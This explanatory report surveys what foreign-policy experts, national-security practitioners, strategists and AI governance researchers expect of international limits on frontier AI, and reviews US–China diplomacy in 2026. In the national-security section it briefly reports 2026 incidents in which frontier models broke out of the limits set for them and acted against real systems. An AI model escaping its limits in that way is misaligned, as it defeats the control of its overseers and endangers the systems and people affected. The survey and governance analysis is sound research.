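# What Experts and Forecasters Expect of International Limits on AI

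## What is being forecast, and who is asked

International limits on AI are agreements between states to restrict how they, or the companies they govern, develop or use artificial intelligence. Proposals range from a ban on a single military use to a worldwide halt to training more capable systems. Researchers and forecasting platforms have asked several groups how likely such agreements are and when they might come.

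Different groups have considered different outcomes with different deadlines, so no single probability covers international limits on AI. The diplomatic record does support a rough ordering of what is likely. Governments already discuss the dangers of AI, and more talks and narrow arrangements look likely. A ceiling on the computing power used for training, or an enforced pause, looks unlikely in the next few years. As of December 2026, no agreement between states obliges any of them to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The US president says he will not allow global regulation of AI.

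### From dialogue to an enforced pause

The outcomes differ mainly in how much they demand of a government.

| Outcome | What the participants undertake | What they remain free to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | To meet and exchange views or warnings | Everything else |
| Voluntary accord | To follow stated practices, with no legal duty | To drop those practices at any time |
| Binding rules on one use | To forbid, say, an AI system from launching a major strike on its own | To train models of any size for other purposes |
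| Treaty that monitors development | To report large training runs and admit inspectors | To carry on with those runs |
| Compute cap | To keep each training run, or each developer's computing power, below a ceiling | To improve AI by better methods under the ceiling |
| Enforced pause | To halt the training or release of more capable AI, and to act against violators | To keep using existing systems |

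A treaty that only monitors development binds states to share information with each other but does not limit what they develop. Some outcomes can also happen without others. Two governments could agree on a compute cap and never settle a rule on military use, so a forecaster can consistently rate the cap as more likely. The probability of one outcome limits the probability of another only when one includes the other. For example, an enforced pause that includes monitoring cannot be more probable than monitoring.

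Compute thresholds need particular care because many of them do not cap training. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a reference point of about 10²⁶ FLOP in South Korea's AI law and a similar marker in a Chinese standards framework. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training is the usual measure of a model's scale.) Models above that line attract extra scrutiny, but developers may still train them. If a forecasting question asked only whether states would "adopt a compute threshold", such rules might be enough for a yes.

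In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that contains both a compute cap and an enforced pause. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, and they think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many states as possible. Members would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

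That ceiling is a hundred times lower than the South Korean reference point, and low even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so no developer could lawfully repeat either run. To make compliance verifiable, the coalition would also forbid anyone to hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips by methods such as tracking supply chains and power consumption, and inspectors would have physical access to any chips found.

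The cap alone would not pause AI progress, because developers also improve their algorithms. The draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve after four years what took about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would defeat the inspections. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could escalate to other means of disrupting a project. The halt would last until certain conditions are met, which could take decades. The suggested conditions include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence.

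They argue that the halt should be international because the competitors are so close. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if the US and China paused without global enforcement, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A forecaster could think those first stages likely while giving the 10²⁴ ceiling almost no chance.

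### Who gives the answers

AI governance researchers study the rules and institutions that steer AI. Scher and colleagues, for example, are a useful source of forecasts because they know the proposals in detail, but their forecasts may be less reliable because they want one of the proposals to succeed.

Policy practitioners work on or advise government policy, whether or not they specialise in AI. They are better placed than AI scientists to judge what a foreign ministry would sign. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, has surveyed foreign-policy experts on AI among many other subjects. AI scientists' knowledge of the technology helps them judge how soon governments might face a frightening system, but it helps much less in judging whether a legislature would ratify a treaty about it.

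Generalist forecasters predict many kinds of events and are judged by their accuracy. They claim no special knowledge of AI or diplomacy. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the US public for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asks all three groups the same questions, which makes LEAP unusually useful for comparing them.

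Platform users are people who choose to take part on a public forecasting site. On Metaculus, for instance, they have forecast whether the United States and China will conclude an AI treaty. The site combines their entries into one community forecast. Users can revise their entries whenever news breaks, so the community forecast can change from day to day, while survey answers date from the weeks when the survey was open. Panel answers given before the US–China summit of September 2026 and a platform forecast recorded after it therefore reflect different information, in addition to any other differences between the two groups.

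### How to read a forecast

Survey reports usually give a median forecast, the middle answer of the group. Suppose five people put the chance of a treaty at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 70%. The median is 10%, while the average is about 21% because the 70% answer raises it. The median better represents a typical member of the group, but it doesn't show that anyone answered 70%. On a question this contested, the spread of answers can matter as much as the median.

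Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened. The question "Will there be an AI treaty?" cannot be forecast properly until its writer specifies whether signature is enough or ratification is necessary, which states must take part, and what the text must oblige them to do. Two groups' forecasts can differ by a factor of five simply because one read "treaty" as any signed document.

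Forecasts also depend on how the question words its date. A forecast for an event "by 2030" covers all the years until then, while a forecast for "in 2030" covers that year alone. If the chance of a first treaty were 3% in each year from 2027 to 2030, given none before, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 11.5%. But "by 2030" can also mean by the start of that year, which would lower the figure to about 8.7%. Asking whether a treaty will be in force in 2030 is a different question, because a treaty concluded in 2028 would count.

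### Four answers that look alike

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 10% chance that the United States and China ratify an AI treaty by the end of 2030. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events she rates at 10% will happen.

A score on a scale carries less information than a percentage. A respondent might rate the same treaty 2 on a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"). Readers can use such scores to rank outcomes but can't convert them into percentages, because one person's 2 may mean 5% and another's 30%.

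The share of people who expect an event can change greatly when their forecasts barely change. If every member of a panel puts the chance of a treaty at 55%, all of them think it more likely than not, and the share is 100%. If each forecast drops to 45%, the share falls to zero. Some results combine a share with a probability. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if someone builds AI able to outperform humans at every task. A hurried reader could easily mistake the 38%, which is a share of respondents, for the probability of catastrophe.

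Supporting a policy is different from expecting it to be adopted. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, US Representative Yassamin Ansari calls on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but does not say how likely it is to do so. The MIRI draft supports a halt that could last decades, but also says that governments are not ready to accept one.

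### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is slightly misleading, because "super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI of every kind.

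The two governments also agreed on a separate channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China technology specialist Paul Triolo explains that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. His suggestion is a kind of forecast by a policy practitioner, but it can't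 be scored because it includes no number or date.

Expectations for November were modest and fairly specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, hours before he met Xi, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi urged more coordination on safety risks and insisted that AI remain under human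 control. It does not mention the dialogue, and it is unclear whether officials held a session of their own before the deadline.

The most concrete result came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans would take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later in the same interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved. The second version would permit much that the first forbids. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Xi's general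 call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. A forecasting question about "a US–China agreement on military AI by the end of 2026" might therefore resolve yes if official statements counted, and no if the criteria required a written text.

Trump himself sounded more open to limits after the summit. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*, for The Epoch Times, that Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi and promised to work together on "reasonable regulations". Those remarks are weak evidence that a limit is coming, because no terms were published and his speech against global regulation came only a day or so earlier.

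The White House accord of 29 September has firmer written terms but is still voluntary. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump and leading technology companies had signed it to have the firms police themselves, with internal controls and an external auditor. The commitments come from US companies, and no other state is a party.

None of this is a binding international limit on frontier AI, though domestic and regional laws do impose legal duties. As GCSP notes, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage risks, but it sets no ceiling on training. US export controls work more like a compute limit, and the Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres. But Washington imposes those controls on a rival, and China has not agreed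 to any limit. Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

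## What foreign-policy experts expect

Foreign-policy experts mostly expect the major powers to keep separate, competing AI rules. In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked several hundred of them to describe AI governance in 2035. More than 80% placed it closer to rival national frameworks than to common, enforced rules. In two other surveys, one of US national-security practitioners and one of strategists from 72 countries, majorities also expected more danger between the United States and China. These answers are discouraging for supporters of a binding limit, but they do not give the probability of one.

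### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

Brandt and Segal report the survey results in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, which the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) published on 30 July 2026. Both are CFR fellows who work on technology and national security. CFR emailed the survey to its individual and corporate members and to members of the Council of Councils, its network of foreign-policy institutes around the world. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June. Of these, 237 covered all four sections and 119 covered only the first two.

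In the Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how coherent or fragmented they expected international AI governance to be by 2035. Zero meant that "all major countries adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms", and 100 meant that "each major country operates its own competing framework".

The published results reverse the questionnaire's scale, so a high number means coherence. The published mean was 32 and the median 29, which correspond to 68 and 71 on the slider that respondents saw. More than 80% of the published scores were below 50, and 52% were below 30. Anyone who reads the published mean against the questionnaire's labels will wrongly conclude that experts expect fairly unified rules.

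On a second slider, the experts rated how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, from two or three at one extreme to dozens at the other. They were divided, with 46% expecting the ability to stay concentrated and 54% expecting it to spread. Only 10% gave a score between 40 and 60. The split matters for international limits because a deal between Washington and Beijing would cover most frontier development if only a few developers in those two countries could do it, but much less if dozens of states and companies could.

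CFR combined the two sliders into four possible worlds. The most favorable to a US–China limit is "Regulated Bipolarity", in which capability is concentrated and governance is coherent. More than 80% of respondents scored coherence below 50, so fewer than one in five can have placed 2035 in that world or in "Inclusive Governance", where governance is also coherent but capability is more diffuse. Respondents also rated their confidence in each estimate, and they were not very sure of their scores, showing what Brandt and Segal describe as "a high degree of epistemic humility".

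### Why a score of 32 is not a 32% chance

The 32 measures how coherent respondents expected the rules to be, not the probability that the rules would be coherent.

Two people with very different views of a treaty's chances can give the same score. One may be sure that the United States, China and the European Union will each keep their own framework, with only limited shared testing standards, and score that world 32. Another may see a 10% chance of fully common, enforced rules, which would score 100, and a 90% chance of a world that scores 25, for an average of 32.5. CFR asked for a "best estimate" without specifying whether that meant the average or the most likely outcome, so the second person could just as reasonably have answered 25.

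A treaty can also exist without coherent governance. If a dozen middle-sized states bound themselves to strict limits while the United States and China stayed out, the world would still score low on coherence. The major powers could also make governance more coherent without a treaty by passing near-identical domestic laws. The respondents did not treat the two as the same thing. Later in the survey, more than 70% said that a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, but a sizeable minority did not.

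In the third section, CFR asked directly how likely it was that a multilateral treaty with legally binding obligations "regarding the development or deployment of frontier AI systems" would be in force by 2035. The treaty also had to include verification or enforcement "beyond voluntary reporting". CFR's model was the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Respondents chose from five answers ranging from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

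This is the closest the survey comes to a forecast of a binding international limit, but Brandt and Segal do not discuss the answers in their text.

Under CFR's wording, only a multilateral treaty that is in force would count. That excludes a treaty that has only been signed, a voluntary accord, and a deal between only the United States and China. But CFR set no minimum number of members and did not require either power to join, so a small treaty with inspectors could count. The treaty also did not have to include a compute cap or a pause. Someone could therefore sensibly answer "likely" while giving almost no chance to a worldwide halt like the one Scher and colleagues drafted.

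### The favoured route to an agreement

The next question began, "If a binding multilateral AI governance framework emerges by 2035", and asked who was most likely to have driven it. Respondents could choose:

- the United States and close partners
- the European Union
- a US–China bilateral agreement
- a process led by the United Nations
- a coalition of Global South states
- a private-sector initiative that states later adopt
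- something else

The US–China agreement came first among the seven options. Brandt and Segal say it received "a plurality" but give no percentage in their text, so its share could be anything from about 15% to just under 50%. The result might reflect broad agreement or only a narrow lead. They report that respondents also expected the European Union to be an important driver.

CFR's question opens with "if", so respondents answer it assuming that a framework has emerged, whatever they think of its chances. Two people who disagree about how likely a framework is can therefore give the same answer. Suppose an expert thinks a framework is 5% likely and that, if one emerges, there is a 40% chance that a US–China deal drove it. She then gives that route a 2% chance overall. If she raised the chance of a framework to 50%, the route's chance would rise to 20%, but her answer to CFR's question would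 not change.

The question also describes at least two steps. Washington and Beijing must first agree, and other states must then join or copy their agreement. A binding agreement between the two powers alone would still be an international limit, but it would not be the multilateral framework in CFR's question.

Brandt and Segal's shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, calls the US–China route "a dim prospect" given the state of relations between the two countries. This is their own judgement, not a survey result. Their colleague Chris McGuire, who doubted that the September summit left room for much more, agrees. His *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on 24 September, the day Trump received Xi at the White House, describes a US–China deal on AI as "extremely unlikely today".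 McGuire's view deserves some weight because he led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. But he gives no number or date, as with his comment on the summit. He also thinks Washington can take steps now to improve the odds later.

### Events that could change the outlook

CFR asked respondents how much each of seven events would shift their estimates if it happened within three years. More than 70% said that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, about the same share as for a binding treaty, and only 9% expected an accident to have minimal effect. Respondents were more divided over mass protests against AI, which 44% expected to make governance more coherent and 35% expected to have little effect.

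The damaging event was a US–China "military conflict or acute crisis", which 53% of respondents thought would fragment governance. That wording would include a standoff without fighting. Brandt and Segal reason that an outright conflict would probably speed up AI development and put a bilateral agreement out of reach. The route that experts favour therefore depends heavily on the US–China relationship, which many of them distrust.

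Forty-three percent of respondents thought a treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal found this surprising and suggest that respondents may have been thinking of Cold War arms control agreements, which were designed to limit how many actors had the weapons. If so, these respondents imagined a treaty that restricts who may build frontier AI, and it would be harder to persuade countries that do not yet build it to accept such a treaty.

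CFR asked respondents to rate each event separately, assuming it had happened. Respondents did not choose the most likely trigger or estimate the chance of an accident, so an expert who thought a serious accident almost impossible could still have said that one would bring governments together. Brandt and Segal therefore overstate the accident result when they write in their takeaways article that more than 70% of respondents "say a serious AI accident is the most likely trigger for change".

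### How far the sample can be trusted

CFR says it wanted to capture expert expectations and did not aim for a statistically representative sample. It invited only people in its own network, and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more willing to reply. About 230 respondents gave details about themselves.

Many of the respondents were not foreign-policy officials. A third worked in the private sector outside AI, 22% in academia or research institutions, 12% in national government, 11% in think tanks and 10% in AI companies or AI infrastructure. Only 28% named international relations or security studies as their main field. Brandt and Segal do not report the answers of international-relations scholars separately, so the survey cannot be used as a poll of that profession.

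The survey's most serious weakness is where its respondents were based. About 84% were in North America and only 3%, or about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific. Any US–China agreement needs the Chinese government's consent, but the survey included almost no one well placed to report that government's views. The North American respondents could also have produced the main finding alone. If all of them had scored coherence below 50 and nobody else had, the total would still have passed 80%.

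Age matters less for the governance result. Of the respondents who gave an age, 41% were 65 or over. If the whole sample had that age profile and every older respondent scored coherence below 50, about two-thirds of the younger ones would still have had to do the same for the total to reach 80%. Age matters more for the capabilities result. Brandt and Segal report that 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration, as did 53% of those aged 50 to 64 but only 32% of those aged 65 or over. In the two younger groups combined, about 57% expected concentration, which reverses the result for the full sample.

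On a scale from 1 to 5, 39% of the experts rated their familiarity with AI's technical side at 4 or 5, compared with 73% for international relations. Their weaker technical knowledge matters most if the chance of a treaty depends on how quickly AI becomes alarming, because they may misjudge that speed.

### National-security practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national-security specialists, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. This group was much closer to government. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years' experience there.

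The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute was a partner. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, quotes the funder's national-security lead calling the work a "wake up call for policymakers". The funder therefore has a stake in how people read the results, though that does not make the answers wrong.

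Most respondents (54%) said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, while 7% said it would reduce the risk and 27% were uncertain. Most of the remaining 12% thought the effect would depend on such things as how states use AI and which country is ahead. Among diplomatic risks, respondents worried most about the lack of international norms for military AI, which more than a third rated as extremely concerning.

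The experts strongly supported some limits on military use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them which red lines they would propose, and 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. About 70% would bar AI from starting military actions on its own that could lead to escalation between states, and 56% would forbid it from using lethal force without human authorisation. The summary page for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* adds answers from the section on nuclear weapons, which 42 specialists completed. Of these, 72% backed confidence-building measures on AI, such as sharing information about its role in nuclear command, and 59% backed using AI to help verify treaties.

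These figures measure support, but they suggest which limits US officials would resist least. The near-unanimity on nuclear decisions is consistent with the Trump–Xi understanding that Bessent described in November, which concerned human involvement in military decisions, although the survey did not cover that understanding. According to IST's press release, respondents were also sceptical that norms and other diplomatic measures would reduce the risk. They could still expect countries to adopt a norm while doubting that it would work.

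Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The press release misreported this as "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", which confuses the median probability with a share of respondents.

Both surveys closed too early to capture reactions to incidents that came to light in July and August, in which frontier models broke out of the limits set for them and acted against real systems. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the answers. The incidents are also a first, weak test of the CFR respondents' belief that an accident would bring governments together. In September the United States and China moved in the predicted direction by agreeing on a channel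 for AI incidents, but they accepted no binding limit. The test is weak because the two governments might have agreed on the channel anyway, and the respondents may have taken "serious AI-related accident" to mean something far worse.

### Strategists on great-power relations and AI progress

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners for the Atlantic Council, another US think tank. The survey was open from 14 November to 5 December 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Global Foresight 2036 survey* (2026), so it predates all three 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi. Its findings about great powers and AI progress are relevant to the prospects for an international limit on AI, but they do not measure the chance of one.

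Seventy percent of respondents believed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. More than 40% expected another world war in the same period, and 43% of that group thought it would most likely start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. About nine in ten expected the United States and China to be competing for supremacy in 2036, in a world of two blocs or of several powers.

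Just over half of CFR's respondents (53%) thought a US–China conflict would fragment AI governance. If a clash over Taiwan would have that effect, the many strategists who expect one have a reason to doubt any agreement that depends on Washington and Beijing. But the 53% and the 70% shouldn't be multiplied, because they come from different people answering different questions, and the 70% is a share of respondents, not a probability.

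The rise in concern about Taiwan may also partly reflect who replied each year. US citizens made up just under 55% of the 357 respondents to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) and about 52% (231 of 447) in the latest round, *Global Foresight 2036*. China's perspective is nearly absent here too, since only one respondent in the latest round was a Chinese citizen.

The strategists expected AI to advance quickly, and 58% believed the world would have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. The survey defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". IST's practitioners were more confident still. Their median best guess for "AGI-like" systems was 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035, the year for which CFR's respondents scored governance. So the pessimism about common rules does not seem to come from a belief that AI will stall and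 leave governments with little to regulate, although no single survey asked the same people about both AI progress and common rules.

Of the strategists, 56% also expected AI's effect on global affairs over the decade to be positive on balance, while 32% expected it to be negative, up three percentage points in a year. People who expect a technology to do good may see less need to restrict it, and may expect governments to agree.

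Agreement among such experts does not guarantee accuracy. In the same survey, 58% expected China to be the world's leading economic power by 2036. Aylward and colleagues published a rebuttal by two of the Atlantic Council's own economics specialists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, who called the experts "very likely wrong" because the forecast matched what Washington had believed before the pandemic and China's growth had since slowed. They calculated that, at 2025 growth rates, China would not overtake the United States in nominal GDP until 2041.

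## What AI governance researchers have been asked

There seems to be no survey of AI governance researchers, as a group, on the probability or date of a binding limit. One web search and two searches of a preprint archive found none, but so few searches could have missed one.

Several surveys have asked researchers for probabilities and dates, mainly for catastrophes and the arrival of highly capable AI. They have mostly asked whether researchers support treaties, compute limits and pauses, rather than how likely they are. The closest thing to a forecast of such measures is from 2024, when 22 European experts rated the likelihood of global treaties or governance bodies by the end of the decade, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Most wanted them, but only about a quarter thought them likely.

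### Surveys from 2022 and 2023

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to the right people but didn't ask them what they expect of international limits on AI. Max Räuker and Michael Aird ran it for the think tank in October and November 2022. They sent it to 229 people who they believed knew AI governance from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to humanity's far future, and 107 (47%) replied.

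Räuker and Aird asked respondents to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and to predict when developers will build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as industrialisation did). They also listed 53 "intermediate goals", which were more specific than reducing AI risk in general but less specific than a single project, and asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each one. The answers measure support for funding and aren't even a rough guide to how likely a goal is to be achieved. A researcher might want funders to back work on a treaty because she thinks governments won't reach one without help.

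The two announced the survey in March 2023, posting as MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), and kept the results in a separate folder that readers could ask to see. In July, Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept a policy on how readers may share its contents. The answers also predate ChatGPT. In a later comment on Rethink Priorities' survey, one of the team regretted this timing because ChatGPT opened up new chances to influence policy.

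Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed a smaller group for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They invited 92 leading experts between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 replied (55%). About half of those who replied (25) worked at "AGI labs", the survey's term for companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind that are trying to build AGI or doing similar research. Many of the answers therefore came from employees of companies that a limit would restrict.

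The respondents rated 50 statements about what these companies should do, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). They strongly supported pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities in a model, with a mean score of 1.6. Lab employees supported this somewhat less than everyone else (1.4 against 1.9), but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Registering large training runs with a state body in advance scored 1.1.

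None of this involves an agreement between states. A company can halt one project after a failed safety test without any international pause, and Schuett and colleagues treat the feasibility of coordinated pausing as an open question. They also suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements, which is easier to do when none specifies how long a pause would last or what it would cost.

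AI scientists, a different group from governance researchers, have been asked a related question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. Asked what pace of AI progress they would prefer, respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Someone who wants slower progress may still oppose a treaty, for example because she would rather leave the decision to companies.

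### A likelihood question from 2024

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking for a forecast. In April 2024 they invited 203 experts on digital and AI policy in Europe to a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out the full range of expert opinion. Twenty-two people (11%) responded in the first round and 19 in the second, with 29 different people taking part across the two. The first-round respondents were eight academics, seven people from NGOs and think tanks, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. The published percentages combine these groups, so they reflect the views of both researchers and practitioners.

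One statement said that by the end of the decade, multilateral treaties or governance bodies would have established "robust instruments of global AI governance". Respondents rated it twice, once for likelihood and once for desirability, each on a five-point scale. With so few respondents, it is easy to turn the percentages back into people:

| Score | Likelihood (22 people) | Desirability (21 people) |
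|---|---|---|
| 1 (very unlikely or very undesirable) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 (very likely or very desirable) | 1 | 12 |

Eighty-six percent of respondents considered the outcome desirable or very desirable, and 27 percent considered it likely or very likely. The average score was 4.4 for desirability and 2.9 for likelihood.

Ojanen and colleagues call this a sharp contrast between a universal consensus on the need for international coordination and its "perceived low probability". The contrast is real, but they slightly overstate both the consensus and the low probability. Three people did not rate the outcome desirable, and 14 of 22 rated its likelihood at the middle of the scale or higher. A middle score can't be read as 50%, though, since respondents may have used it to mean "I don't know".

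The wording also covers much more than a binding limit. A UN body with no power to restrict anyone might count as a robust instrument of governance, and a treaty would count even without a compute cap or a pause. The Council on Foreign Relations also offered answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely", but its question specified legal obligations and verification.

A second statement was that in the next few years safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on developing and deploying ever larger and more capable models, including open-source ones. Ten of the 22 respondents rated this unlikely or very unlikely, and nine chose the middle of the scale. One respondent pointed out that even the EU, among the regions most open to regulation, had settled for "very basic safeguards" on the largest open-source models. The statement did not require an international agreement, so restrictions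 by individual governments would have counted.

Only 10 of 21 respondents (48%) wanted those restrictions, and five considered them undesirable. Support was much lower for severe restrictions than for global governance in general. The drop may partly reflect the mention of open-source models, because some respondents worried more about a few companies accumulating power than about safety. Still, the drop is a reason to doubt that everyone who favours "global AI governance" would favour a cap or a pause.

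The remaining relevant items in the two surveys, together with the two on severe restrictions, are easier to compare side by side.

| Survey | Item | Kind of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | Companies should pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities | Support | Mean 1.6 on a scale from −2 to 2 |
| Schuett and colleagues | Companies should register large training runs with a state body | Support | Mean 1.1 |
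| Schuett and colleagues | Companies should not deploy models far more capable than any existing one | Support | Mean 0.6 |
| Ojanen and colleagues | Severe restrictions on larger models within a few years | Likelihood score | 45% unlikely or very unlikely |
| Ojanen and colleagues | The same restrictions | Support | 48% desirable or very desirable |
| Ojanen and colleagues | The EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI | Support | 58% agree or strongly agree |
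| Ojanen and colleagues | International agreements and treaties as a forum for cooperation | Importance | 58% chose the top two of five scores |

The item on treaties as a forum included the OECD and the Hiroshima Process among its examples. Both work largely through voluntary commitments, so a respondent could score the item highly without wanting binding rules. In the same question, cooperation through the United Nations scored considerably lower than the other forums. The first-round statement on global governance used the UN as its example, which may have lowered its likelihood scores.

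No item in the table separately measures feasibility, meaning whether governments could design, verify and enforce a limit if they agreed to one. Ojanen and colleagues describe unpopular odds as "less probable and feasible", but their rating scale measured only likelihood. A respondent could not report thinking that inspectors could easily monitor large data centres but that no government would ever admit them.

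### Why high support can go with a low forecast

On the global governance item, 18 people called the outcome desirable, but only six called it likely. At least 12 people therefore called it desirable without calling it likely.

A researcher can consistently support a limit that she thinks is unlikely to be adopted. Her support depends on what she thinks the limit would do, but her forecast depends on what governments will do, and several of them must usually act together. For example, she might strongly support a US–China compute cap but see a 50% chance that Washington will accept one in principle, a 40% chance that Beijing will then accept it too, and a 25% chance that the two will then agree on inspections and ratify the result. Her forecast would be 5%. If she became convinced that the cap would save millions of lives, her support would grow, but her forecast would stay at 5% unless the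 governments were convinced too.

The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind seem to hold a similar mix of views. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), they agreed at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development, but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. A company that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage, so its leader can prefer a common limit and still keep racing if he doubts that one will be agreed.

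Of the European panel's members, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86% called this undesirable or very undesirable. These experts do not seem to have simply predicted the future they preferred, which makes their likelihood scores more informative. It also means that a survey of their preferences would not show what they expect.

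### What surveys have asked since

The Millennium Project, an international futures-research organisation, has asked experts what global governance of AGI would need. The first phase of its *Future AI* (2026) study collected answers to 22 questions from 55 AGI leaders in the United States, China, Europe, Canada and Russia. In the second phase, 335 people from 65 countries took part in an online Delphi, where they could return at any time to read one another's comments. The organisers deliberately recruited people from outside AI, including politicians, diplomats and international lawyers, according to the *AGI Governance Phase 2 draft* (2024). The result was a list of 41 potential requirements and five models for a supranational system, none of which is a forecast.

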